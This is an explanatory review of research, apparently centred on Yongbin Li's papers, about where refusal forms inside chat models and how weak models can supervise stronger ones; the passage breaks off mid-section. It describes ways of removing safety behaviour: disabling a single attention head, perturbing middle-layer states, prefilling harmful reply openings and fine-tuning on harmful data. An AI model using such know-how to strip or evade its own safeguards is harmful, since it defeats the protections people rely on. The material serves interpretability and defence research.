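# Yongbin Li's Research on Where Safety Sits in Language Models and How Weak Models Can Supervise Strong Ones

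## The four papers and the ideas needed to read them

Yongbin Li is a computer scientist at Tongyi Lab, an AI lab at the Chinese company Alibaba. He is the corresponding author of four papers, published between 2024 and 2026, on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Two are about finding the parts of a chat model that make it refuse harmful requests. The other two are about how a weak supervisor can train a model more capable than itself. This setup is a small-scale stand-in for people training AI systems whose work they cannot check.

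### Li and his co-authors

Li describes himself on his website as a Tsinghua University graduate who works on language models, code, conversational AI and agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). He is also responsible for the language-model technology in several Alibaba products, including the coding assistant Tongyi Lingma and the customer-service system Tongyi Xiaomi. He says he has published more than 90 papers at major conferences since 2020.

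Safety is a small part of that. The *Yongbin Li* author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists 13 papers for 2026. Nine are about agents, role-playing or code, and none is about refusal or weak supervision. The archive leaves out some conferences, including the one that published the latest of the four safety papers, but the proportions are still clear.

Zhenhong Zhou is the lead author of both papers on refusal. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies the intermediate numbers that a model computes before it replies. It appeared in November 2024 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) then studies a smaller component, the attention head. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted the paper for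 2025.

Hao Lang is the lead author on the two supervision papers, which appeared in the AI alignment track of AAAI, a general AI conference. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had a strong model argue both sides of a question to help train a weaker one. They posted the paper in January 2025, and AAAI published it that April. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which AAAI published in March 2026, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the weak model's labels only where the strong model seemed to need them.

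A corresponding author answers for a paper and is often the senior researcher behind it, while the first author has usually done most of the work. Li is the sole corresponding author of three of the papers and shares the role with Junfeng Fang of the University of Science and Technology of China on the attention-head paper. Teams of three to nine people wrote the papers, so the claims are not Li's alone. Li does not seem to have given a talk or interview about safety, so the papers are the only evidence of his views on it.

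The four papers are also weak evidence of a single plan. Only Li and his colleague Fei Huang co-wrote all four. The attention-head paper builds on the hidden-state paper, and the selective-labels paper refers back to the debate paper, but Lang and colleagues cite neither of Zhou's papers in either of theirs. These are two separate lines of work with a senior author in common, though the title of a report like this one may suggest a single research program.

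### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

The phrase "weak-to-strong" makes the two lines of research look more closely related than they are. In the hidden-state paper, Zhou and colleagues call their method "Weak-to-Strong Explanation". The weak models are tiny classifiers, such as a neural network with a single layer of 100 units, and the strong model is the language model whose internal numbers they sort into harmful and harmless. This method studies the language model without training it.

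Weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of Lang's two papers, is a training method that a group at OpenAI led by Collin Burns introduced in 2023. A small model labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a large model trains on those labels. The hope is that the large model becomes more accurate than the small one, because the flawed labels draw out abilities it already has. This method shares only the words "weak-to-strong" with the previous idea. It changes the strong model's parameters, and the only question is how well that model performs afterwards.

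### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. If the prompt is "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", a small program first splits it into tokens. The model then looks up a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for each token.

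These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model from Meta that appears in both of Zhou's papers, has 32 layers. The 70-billion-parameter models in the hidden-state paper have 80. Each layer adds something to the vector at every position. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

A layer does its work in two steps, and the first of them, attention, is the only point at which information moves between tokens. Each layer has a number of attention heads working in parallel: 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, which makes 1,024 in the whole model. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to 1. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum

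$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector that the head derives from token $j$'s hidden state. In the knife prompt, one head might put most of the question mark's weight on "sharpen" and another might put it on "knife". The second step of the layer is a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

After the last layer only the final position matters for what comes next. Call the hidden state there $z$, and let $u_t$ be the list of numbers that the model stores for a token $t$ in its vocabulary. The probability that $t$ comes next is

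$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z \cdot u_t}}{\sum_k e^{z \cdot u_k}},$$

where $k$ runs over the whole vocabulary.

The product $z \cdot u_t$ is the token's score, or logit, and the formula turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

The first words of a reply therefore strongly affect the rest. The model is likely to refuse if the reply begins with "I cannot" and to answer if it begins with "Sure, here is". This is why Zhou and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every layer for the prompt's last token, the position from which the model produces the first token of its reply.

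Where do the parameters come from? In pre-training, a developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has had no specific training to refuse anything. Safety alignment comes afterwards. It is further training that makes the model decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the attention-head paper Zhou and colleagues write the first half of that aim as a quantity to minimise,

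$$-\log p(R_\perp \mid x_{\mathcal{H}}; \theta),$$

where $x_{\mathcal{H}}$ is a harmful request, $R_\perp$ is a refusal such as one that begins "I cannot", and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The smaller the quantity, the more probable the refusal. The formula leaves out the other half, and a model trained on it alone might well refuse to discuss kitchen knives.

The two main chat models in the attention-head paper, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, were both trained from the base model Llama-2-7b, so a feature they share may come from pre-training. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an aligned model to answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

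### Reading a model and changing it

Zhou's two papers use different kinds of evidence. The hidden-state paper mostly extracts information from the model's hidden states without changing its computation, while the attention-head paper mostly modifies the model and records how its behaviour changes.

The main tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property from them. To build a probe for harmfulness, a researcher collects hidden states from one layer for prompts already marked harmful or harmless, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total passes a threshold. Zhou and colleagues trained two new probes for each layer, a linear one and the 100-unit network,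 and held back 30% of their examples for testing. They kept the probes small because a large classifier might learn to identify harmful prompts on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the language model.

A second reading tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normally predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state. The output is a list of words, which is much easier to interpret than a vector. It is also easier to over-interpret, because the final step is fitted to the last layer and a vector from a middle layer may not mean the same thing there. In the early layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues got only meaningless tokens from the lens, even though their probes could already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones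 at that depth.

Reading has a more basic limit, which a toy model shows. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, $h$ and $r$, which both equal 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one. The rest of the model ignores $h$ and refuses whenever $r$ is 1. Setting $h$ to 0 for all prompts therefore doesn't change the refusals, while setting $r$ to 0 ends them. But a probe that reads either number will classify every prompt correctly, so its score alone can't show which number the model uses to refuse.

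Something similar happens in real models. Zhou and colleagues found that probes for harm work about as well on base models as on aligned ones, although the logit lens showed no sign of refusal taking shape in the base model's middle layers. The base model has the information about harm and probably uses it to predict text, but that information doesn't lead to a refusal.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on it. The standard method is ablation, which means disabling one part and observing what changes. A researcher can ablate an attention head by making it spread its weights evenly, so that it no longer picks out any particular token, or by shrinking its output to almost nothing, so that later layers barely receive it. If refusals disappear after either change while the model otherwise works normally, the head was contributing to refusal.

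The proviso that the model still works normally matters because a badly damaged model also stops refusing. When Zhou and colleagues disabled too many heads at once, the models began to produce nonsense. Disabling a head that matters may also have no visible effect, because large networks have a good deal of redundancy and another part may compensate.

### Attack success rate

Both of Zhou's papers measure behaviour by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For a set $Q$ of harmful requests,

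$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{x \in Q} \mathbf{1}\left[D(\text{reply to } x) = \text{harmful}\right],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if a judge $D$ classes the reply as harmful and 0 if not. A rate of 0.04 means that the model answered 4 requests in 100. Despite the name, no attack need be involved. Researchers use the same measure for plain requests, for jailbreaks and for models with a part disabled.

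The results depend heavily on how the replies are judged. For the hidden-state paper, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, score the replies. For the attention-head paper, Zhou and colleagues counted any reply containing one of about forty listed words and phrases as a refusal. They also counted very short or repetitive replies as harmless, which keeps most of the nonsense from a damaged model out of the harmful total. The list includes "However" and "In fact", so a reply that gives harmful help but uses either phrase counts as a refusal. An evasive reply that avoids all forty counts as a success for the attacker. It is hard to guess which kind of error is more common.

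On plain harmful requests, the unmodified Llama-2-7b-chat has a rate of 0 in the hidden-state paper and 0.04 in the attention-head paper, and the unmodified Vicuna-7b-v1.5 has rates of 0.11 and 0.27. The two papers use different judges, sets of requests and prompt formats, so their rates are not directly comparable. Comparisons within a paper, before and after a change, are more reliable.

The measure is also blind to harmless requests. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0.

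### Two questions

The first two papers study where, between the prompt and the first word of the reply, a chat model produces a refusal. Probes, the logit lens and ablation each give part of an answer, and these parts may not agree.

Safety alignment depends on people who can tell a good reply from a bad one. Lang's papers study how people can supervise models whose work they cannot check. Lang and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, far more than any human reviewer could assess. Nobody can run that experiment yet with people as the weak supervisors, so they use a small language model in place of the reviewer and a larger one in place of the future model. They mostly measure accuracy on questions with known answers and do not use attack success rate.

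## Which layers recognise harm and which produce refusal

In the hidden-state paper, Zhou and colleagues divide the process by which a chat model refuses a prompt into three stages. In the first few layers, the hidden states of harmful and normal prompts become easy to tell apart. In the middle layers, about 16 to 24 in a 32-layer model, a harmful prompt leads to rough guesses at a reply, such as "sorry", "illegal" or "unable", while a normal prompt leads to guesses such as "sure" or "glad". The late layers refine these guesses into the opening of a refusal or an answer.

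Zhou and colleagues place the recognition of harm before the middle layers and the wording of the refusal after them, with the middle layers linking the two. They credit safety alignment with creating this link and think jailbreaks work by disrupting it. The common summary that safety sits in the middle layers leaves out most of this account.

### The evidence for three stages

Zhou and colleagues studied base and chat versions of five families of open models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Vicuna and Falcon), ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts from three public benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write 250 normal prompts each. They trained their two probes at each layer, on the prompt's last token.

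The probes did no better than guessing before the first layer, but their accuracy approached 80% after it and passed 95% within a few more layers. Base models gave almost the same results despite having no safety training, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn the concept of harm during pre-training and that alignment connects it to refusal.

The evidence for that connection comes from the logit lens. In the chat models, the middle layers decode to similar words for most harmful prompts. In the base version of Llama-2-7b, they decode to neutral words such as "answer" whether or not the prompt is harmful. Zhou and colleagues call the words decoded from the chat models "emotions", which is a little misleading because they define a negative token only as one that usually begins a refusal.

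They also used a probe to distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful prompts and normal prompts. By the sixth layer it was at least 97% accurate in all ten chat models. They conclude that a jailbreak leaves the recognition of harm intact, but this doesn't quite follow, because some jailbreaks end in a string of near-gibberish that the probe could detect even if the model hadn't recognised any harm. A more informative test would train a probe on only plain harmful and normal prompts, then check how it classifies jailbreaks. In a causal test, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the middle-layer state directly, and all seven models then answered more harmful requests. That state therefore affects refusal, though jailbreaks may still work in some other way.

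### Top-K Intermediate Consistency

Zhou and colleagues wanted a number for how similar a model's middle-layer guesses are across prompts. For each prompt, the logit lens gives the $k$ highest-scoring tokens at layer $l$. Rank these tokens by how many prompts produce them, and let $s_i$ be the share of prompts that produce the $i$-th most common one. The Top-K Intermediate Consistency of the layer is

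$$C_l = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_k}{k}.$$

The score is the average share of prompts that produce each of the layer's $k$ most common guesses. Zhou and colleagues used $k = 5$, so a score of 1 means every prompt produces the same five tokens.

The formula measures sameness rather than refusal, so a model whose middle layers decoded to "Sure" for every harmful request would also score highly.

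The table gives each model's consistency on harmful prompts, averaged over eight middle layers, and its attack success rates. The row for Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 in the paper's main table is shifted by one column, so the success rates here come from a later table.

| Model | Consistency | Success rate, plain harmful prompts | Success rate, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
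| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13b-v1.5 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

Zhou and colleagues report a correlation between consistency and attack success of −0.516 for plain harmful prompts and −0.810 for jailbreaks, though the paper's own figures give about −0.46 and −0.80. With seven models, a correlation has to be stronger than ±0.754 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the result for plain prompts isn't significant. This is largely because the older Mistral model answers far more harmful requests than either Vicuna model, although its guesses are more consistent.

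The jailbreak result passes the test, but the test assumes that the seven models are independent. The two Vicuna models and the two Llama-2 chat models share base models, and the newer Mistral model is a further-trained version of the older one, so the sample is closer to three independent models than seven.

### What did the probes detect?

GPT-4 and Claude wrote all the normal prompts, while the harmful ones came from benchmarks, so a probe could separate the two sets by topic, length or phrasing rather than by harm.

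Zhou and colleagues argue that their probes can't be overfitting, because accuracy is at chance before the first layer. But no classifier could beat chance there, because the probe receives an identical vector for every prompt. Attention hasn't yet moved any information between tokens, so the last token's vector depends on that token alone, and the chat format ends every prompt with the same token. In the three-way test, the linear probe scores exactly 0.313 at this stage in all ten models, as expected if its input contains no information about the prompt.

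In one of two further checks in Appendix B, Zhou and colleagues gave the normal prompts random labels. The probes scored close to 50% on most models and at most about 67% on average. The check was meant to rule out memorisation, but if they tested on held-out prompts, as in the main experiment, even a probe that had memorised its training data would score near chance.

In the other check, the probes had to distinguish GPT-4's prompts from Claude's. These were all harmless and covered similar topics, yet the probes were right about 95% of the time. This is probably the most damaging result in the paper, because the method that supposedly detects harm works just as well when there is no harm to detect. Length may be part of the explanation, since GPT-4's prompts averaged 9.8 tokens and Claude's 13.9, but Zhou and colleagues say they can't confirm this.

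A smaller doubt comes from Appendix E, where Zhou and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that compresses hidden states into a two-dimensional picture. Harmful and normal prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers in most of the chat models, but separated poorly in the base models. Probes are more sensitive than t-SNE, so this doesn't contradict the probe results, but it suggests that the base and chat models differ more than the accuracy curves imply.

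Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of probe in *False Sense of Security*, which cites Zhou's paper as an example of the approach. Their probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 15% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a benchmark not used in its training. This is far below chance, so the probe had probably learned to associate some feature of AdvBench's phrasing with harmless prompts.

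Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of prompts with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The Llama-3.1-8B probe recognised only about 21% of the altered AdvBench prompts as harmless. When they also rephrased the prompts, the probe got 96% right. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, mostly scored above 95% on the original data. Probes on the first, middle and last layers failed in much the same way, and so did probes on base models.

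The models themselves did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. This test used ordinary benchmark prompts rather than the altered ones, so it may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that the models represent harm and that the probes detected something simpler.

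The claim about pre-training needs evidence other than probe accuracy, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026) provides some in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. He studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developer released snapshots from throughout its training, and compared directions in hidden-state space by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text had settled by the end of pre-training, and after the model's later training they still had a cosine of about 0.76 with their earlier versions. The direction associated with refusal had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, compared with 0.07 for a matched random baseline.

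This fits the idea that pre-training supplies the concept and alignment builds most of the refusal. But the evidence comes from only one model, and moral content isn't the same as harmfulness. In Reblitz-Richardson's causal tests on OLMo-3, about three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral directions, and refusal seemed to depend on a narrower cue for harm.

### Separating harm from refusal

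The problem in the earlier toy model also applies to Zhou's probes. In a well-aligned chat model, harm and refusal almost always occur together, so a probe can't distinguish them. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed tokens that the chat format adds. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts clustered together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the whole prompt, the prompts clustered by whether the model refused them, so harmful prompts that it answered sat among the harmless ones.

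Zhou's probes used the end of the whole prompt, so in the chat models they may have picked up the coming refusal as much as the harm. This can't explain the results for base models, which weren't trained to refuse. Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models.

To test whether the two signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction and added each to the hidden states of harmless requests. Either one could make the model refuse. They then added a question to each request asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

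A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that replying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. If the refusal direction only makes negative words more likely, the model would keep saying "No" whether or not it had recognised harm. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work just by prompting refusal words. This explanation fits the harmfulness direction less well, because that direction made the model refuse in one setting and say "Certainly" in the other.

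Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that a jailbreak can't easily suppress one without affecting the other.

Other work locates the two signals in different layers. In the multilingual model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts are furthest apart at layer 9, in the middle of the network. The change that accompanies refusal is about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11, and it points in a nearly unrelated direction. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applies the logit lens to 17 refusals from the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B. "Sorry" is the top guess in none of them at layer 18,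 in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The paper warns that this shows when a word becomes the top guess and doesn't identify where the model decides to refuse.

Both results support Zhou's late stage. The early stage looks shakier, because in the multilingual model harm is most visible in the middle layers.

### Training at a middle layer

Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment (LASA) tests whether a middle layer is a good place to anchor safety training. Chat models are often much less safe in languages that are rare in their training data, such as Swahili. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LASA* that these models understand requests in these languages well enough, but that their safety training is tied to the wording of a few major languages.

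They looked for the layer where hidden states depend most on meaning and least on language. To find it, they translated the same questions into several languages and computed silhouette scores, which measure how tightly the members of a group cluster together compared with other groups. If $S_l^{\text{meaning}}$ is the score when they group translations of the same question, and $S_l^{\text{language}}$ is the score when they group everything in one language, the layer they want is

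$$L^s = \arg\max_l \left(S_l^{\text{meaning}} - S_l^{\text{language}}\right).$$

They call this layer the semantic bottleneck. It is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models they studied, it lies between about 43% and 68% of the way through the network.

For LASA, Yang and colleagues first trained a small classifier to recognise harmful requests from the hidden state at this layer, then trained the whole model to reply with the classifier's output as an extra input. They used only English, Chinese and Korean for safety training and tested the models in ten languages.

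For Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. On one set of Swahili prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 56% to 13%, while six ordinary training methods left it between 44% and 57%. Results got worse as Yang and colleagues moved the classifier towards either end of the network. With the classifier on the last layer, the rate was 8.0%, higher than the best ordinary method's 4.4%.

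This is better evidence for a representation of harm than high accuracy on familiar data, because a classifier that relies on English trigger words won't work in Swahili. Translations may preserve some of the phrasing, so they don't fully remove the problem that Wang and colleagues found. The results also suggest that the most useful information about harm forms in later layers than Zhou's "early layers", where a probe may be detecting surface features.

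LASA adds a component that the original model didn't have, so it doesn't show that an ordinary model uses its middle layers to refuse. It is also less effective when the harm is implicit. Attacks using emoji prompts whose meaning has to be worked out succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 4% for one of the ordinary methods. The main results don't include how many harmless requests the model refuses, so the effect on ordinary users is unclear.

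### Depth in the reply

So far "early" and "late" have referred to layers, but the best-known claim that safety training is shallow concerns token positions in the reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) define shallow safety alignment as training that mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its reply.

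Zhou and colleagues examined the layers at a single token, the last one in the prompt. Qi and colleagues examined the model's output probabilities for each token of the reply. A refusal could therefore involve all 32 layers and still depend on only the first five tokens of the reply.

Qi and colleagues found that the base model Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests in their benchmark, but only 2.1% when they made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by making the first few words of a refusal more likely.

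They then checked whether actual chat models take this shortcut. They fed harmful answers to a chat model and its base model and measured, token by token, how far the two models' predictions differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Some simple algebra shows why training might stop there. If $h$ is a harmful answer to a request $x$, its probability is

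$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Making the first factor zero makes the whole answer impossible, even if the second factor is still 1. The model then has no defence once a reply has started badly. When a reply already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time.

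Their remedy is to train the model to recover. They wrote examples in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then breaks off into a refusal, and trained the model to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right].$$

Here $r$ is the refusal and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k$ is zero, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. The second term pairs harmless requests $x'$ with the model's original replies $y'$ to keep the model helpful. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.2.

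Training on 256 harmful examples cut the 42.1% rate to 2.8%, and the rate after 40 harmful tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general helpfulness slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

Qi and colleagues proposed a limit on how far later fine-tuning can change the first five tokens to address that problem. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the limit and 88.9% without it. The limit could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it can't protect a model that people can download and train themselves.

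Later work extends both findings. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the fixed tokens that introduce the assistant's turn and inserts them partway through a harmful reply. These tokens carry a strong safety signal even deep in the reply, while the reply's own tokens carry a much weaker one. The model evidently still has information about the harm at that point, even though it doesn't act on it.

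### Models that reason before they answer

Zhou, Zhao and Qi all studied models that answer immediately. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, often hundreds of tokens long, so they can settle on a refusal at many more points.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four models they tested, answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers from different chains, so the prompt alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses. Among prompts where the chain made most of the difference, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which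 OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, the likely outcome became clear more gradually over the chain.

Two other studies disagree about where the refusal signal fails. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took refusal directions from ordinary chat models and tracked them, averaged over all layers, in reasoning models from the same families. The signal dropped at the first token of the chain of thought, by a large amount in two of the three pairs of models and a small amount in the third. When the researchers made the models begin with a safety-related word, attack success fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a 7-billion-parameter one, which is causal evidence that the opening affects whether attacks succeed.

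In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), by contrast, the signal in poorly aligned models stays high throughout the reasoning and drops in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models show little or no drop. That study used a probe on the last layer, so the two teams may have measured different things. Neither an average over all layers nor a last-layer probe can show which layers lose the signal, and it isn't yet clear whether Zhou's three stages apply to a reasoning model.

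## Whether a few attention heads or one direction carry refusal

The three-stage account describes whole layers, but refusal may depend on much smaller parts of a model. In the attention-head paper, Zhou and colleagues disabled the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7b-chat one at a time and found that disabling one particular head ended most of the model's refusals. A few months earlier, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had traced refusal to a single direction in hidden-state space. Both results make refusal look surprisingly simple, but later work has complicated them.

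### Scoring the heads

To rank the heads, Zhou and colleagues needed a number for how much each one matters. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after they disable a head. For a harmful prompt $x$, let $P(t)$ be the probability that the reply begins with token $t$, and let $P_{-h}(t)$ be the same probability with head $h$ disabled. Then

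$$\text{Ships}(x, h) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{P_{-h}(t)}.$$

This quantity, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. For example, if a model begins its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, a head scores 0.49 if removing it changes those probabilities to 50% each, and about 0.001 if removing it changes them to 94% and 6%.

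The formula doesn't distinguish a move towards answering from a move between two kinds of refusal. If the second word in the example were "Sorry" instead of "Sure", the scores would be the same. Zhou and colleagues argue that any large change probably leads away from refusal, because refusals are so alike and most heads are so dispensable. Measuring the drop in the probability of refusal would avoid this assumption. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ships as measuring that drop, but the original definition is the divergence.

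A second version of the score covers a whole set of harmful prompts, $Q$. Zhou and colleagues collected the last layer's hidden states for these prompts and used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to extract the main directions along which the states vary. They did the same with a head disabled and added up the angles between the two sets of directions:

$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \phi_r, \qquad \phi_r = \cos^{-1} \sigma_r.$$

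Here $R$ is the number of main directions, and $\sigma_r$ is 1 if the two sets line up perfectly in their $r$-th dimension and 0 if they are at right angles.

Heads may also work together, so Zhou and colleagues wrote a search algorithm called Sahara to find groups of them. It disables each head in turn and keeps the one that changes the hidden states most. It then tests each remaining head alongside it, and continues until the group has up to about five members. Because the search never revises an earlier choice, it can miss two heads that matter only as a pair. It doesn't need full replies, so it took 6 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate text after disabling each head.

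### One head in 1,024

In their first test, Zhou and colleagues picked the highest-scoring head separately for each harmful prompt and made it spread its attention evenly. The average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b-v1.5. In Llama-2, disabling the one head that scored highest for a whole set of prompts had about as large an effect. It raised the rate by 0.63 on the MaliciousInstruct benchmark and by 0.58 on JailbreakBench.

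They also disabled each of the 1,024 heads separately and checked the replies. Most heads made almost no difference. The most important was "2-26", which is head 26 of layer 2 according to an appendix.

Disabling a group of three heads raised the rate to 0.72. Three earlier methods reached between 0.58 and 0.73 by changing 3% to 5% of a model's parameters, while three heads make up 0.018%. Zhou and colleagues call this three orders of magnitude more precise, though 5% is only about 280 times 0.018%. Disabling larger groups lowered the rate as the model began to produce nonsense.

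The model's scores on five language-understanding tests barely changed, so the damage wasn't general. However, all five tests involve choosing between given answers and might miss damage to the model's writing.

The head affects more than the first word of a reply. When Zhou and colleagues made Llama-2 begin its replies agreeably, 35% of its replies on the benchmark AdvBench were harmful, and disabling the head raised this to 68%. The head therefore seems to help the model recover from a bad start, an ability that shallow safety alignment leaves weak.

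### Heads that come from pre-training

Head 2-26 can't produce the refusal itself, since about 30 layers follow it. Zhou and colleagues think it extracts the features that make a request harmful, which later layers then use. They also think such heads come mostly from pre-training, for two reasons. The ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7b-chat overlap considerably with those in Vicuna, which was trained from the same base model. And a hybrid with the base model's attention weights and the chat model's other weights was nearly as safe as the chat model.

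If the hybrid can refuse with attention weights that had no safety training, alignment must act mostly through other weights, chiefly the feed-forward networks. The overlap is weaker evidence, because any head that the whole Llama-2 family depends on would appear in both lists even if it had nothing to do with harm.

A newer paper, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026), supports this division of labour in more models. It compared 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In all 36 models, probes could detect harm more easily in what attention adds to the hidden state than in what the feed-forward networks add, and the gap was widest in early layers. Post-training didn't consistently make harm easier to detect, but it strengthened the feed-forward networks' push towards refusal words in all 18 pairs. The median share of that push from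 the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

Weng and colleagues tested the link by altering early attention, which shifted the refusal signal. Restoring the later feed-forward outputs to their original values removed much of the shift. They measured refusal with a version of the logit lens, which may make refusal appear to form later than it does. They used probes to measure harm, and these have the weaknesses already described.

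### What ablation can show about location

If refusal depends on a head, the model should refuse less often whether Zhou and colleagues even out the head's attention or shrink its output. The table shows the average rise in attack success for groups of one to five heads chosen with the dataset-level score.

| Model and benchmark | Even attention | Shrunken output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, MaliciousInstruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
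| Llama-2-7b-chat, JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, MaliciousInstruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

In Llama-2, the two methods' lists of the ten most important heads hardly overlap. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for feature extraction. They argue that spreading a head's attention evenly stops it from finding the harmful words, while other parts of the network can make up for a head's weak output.

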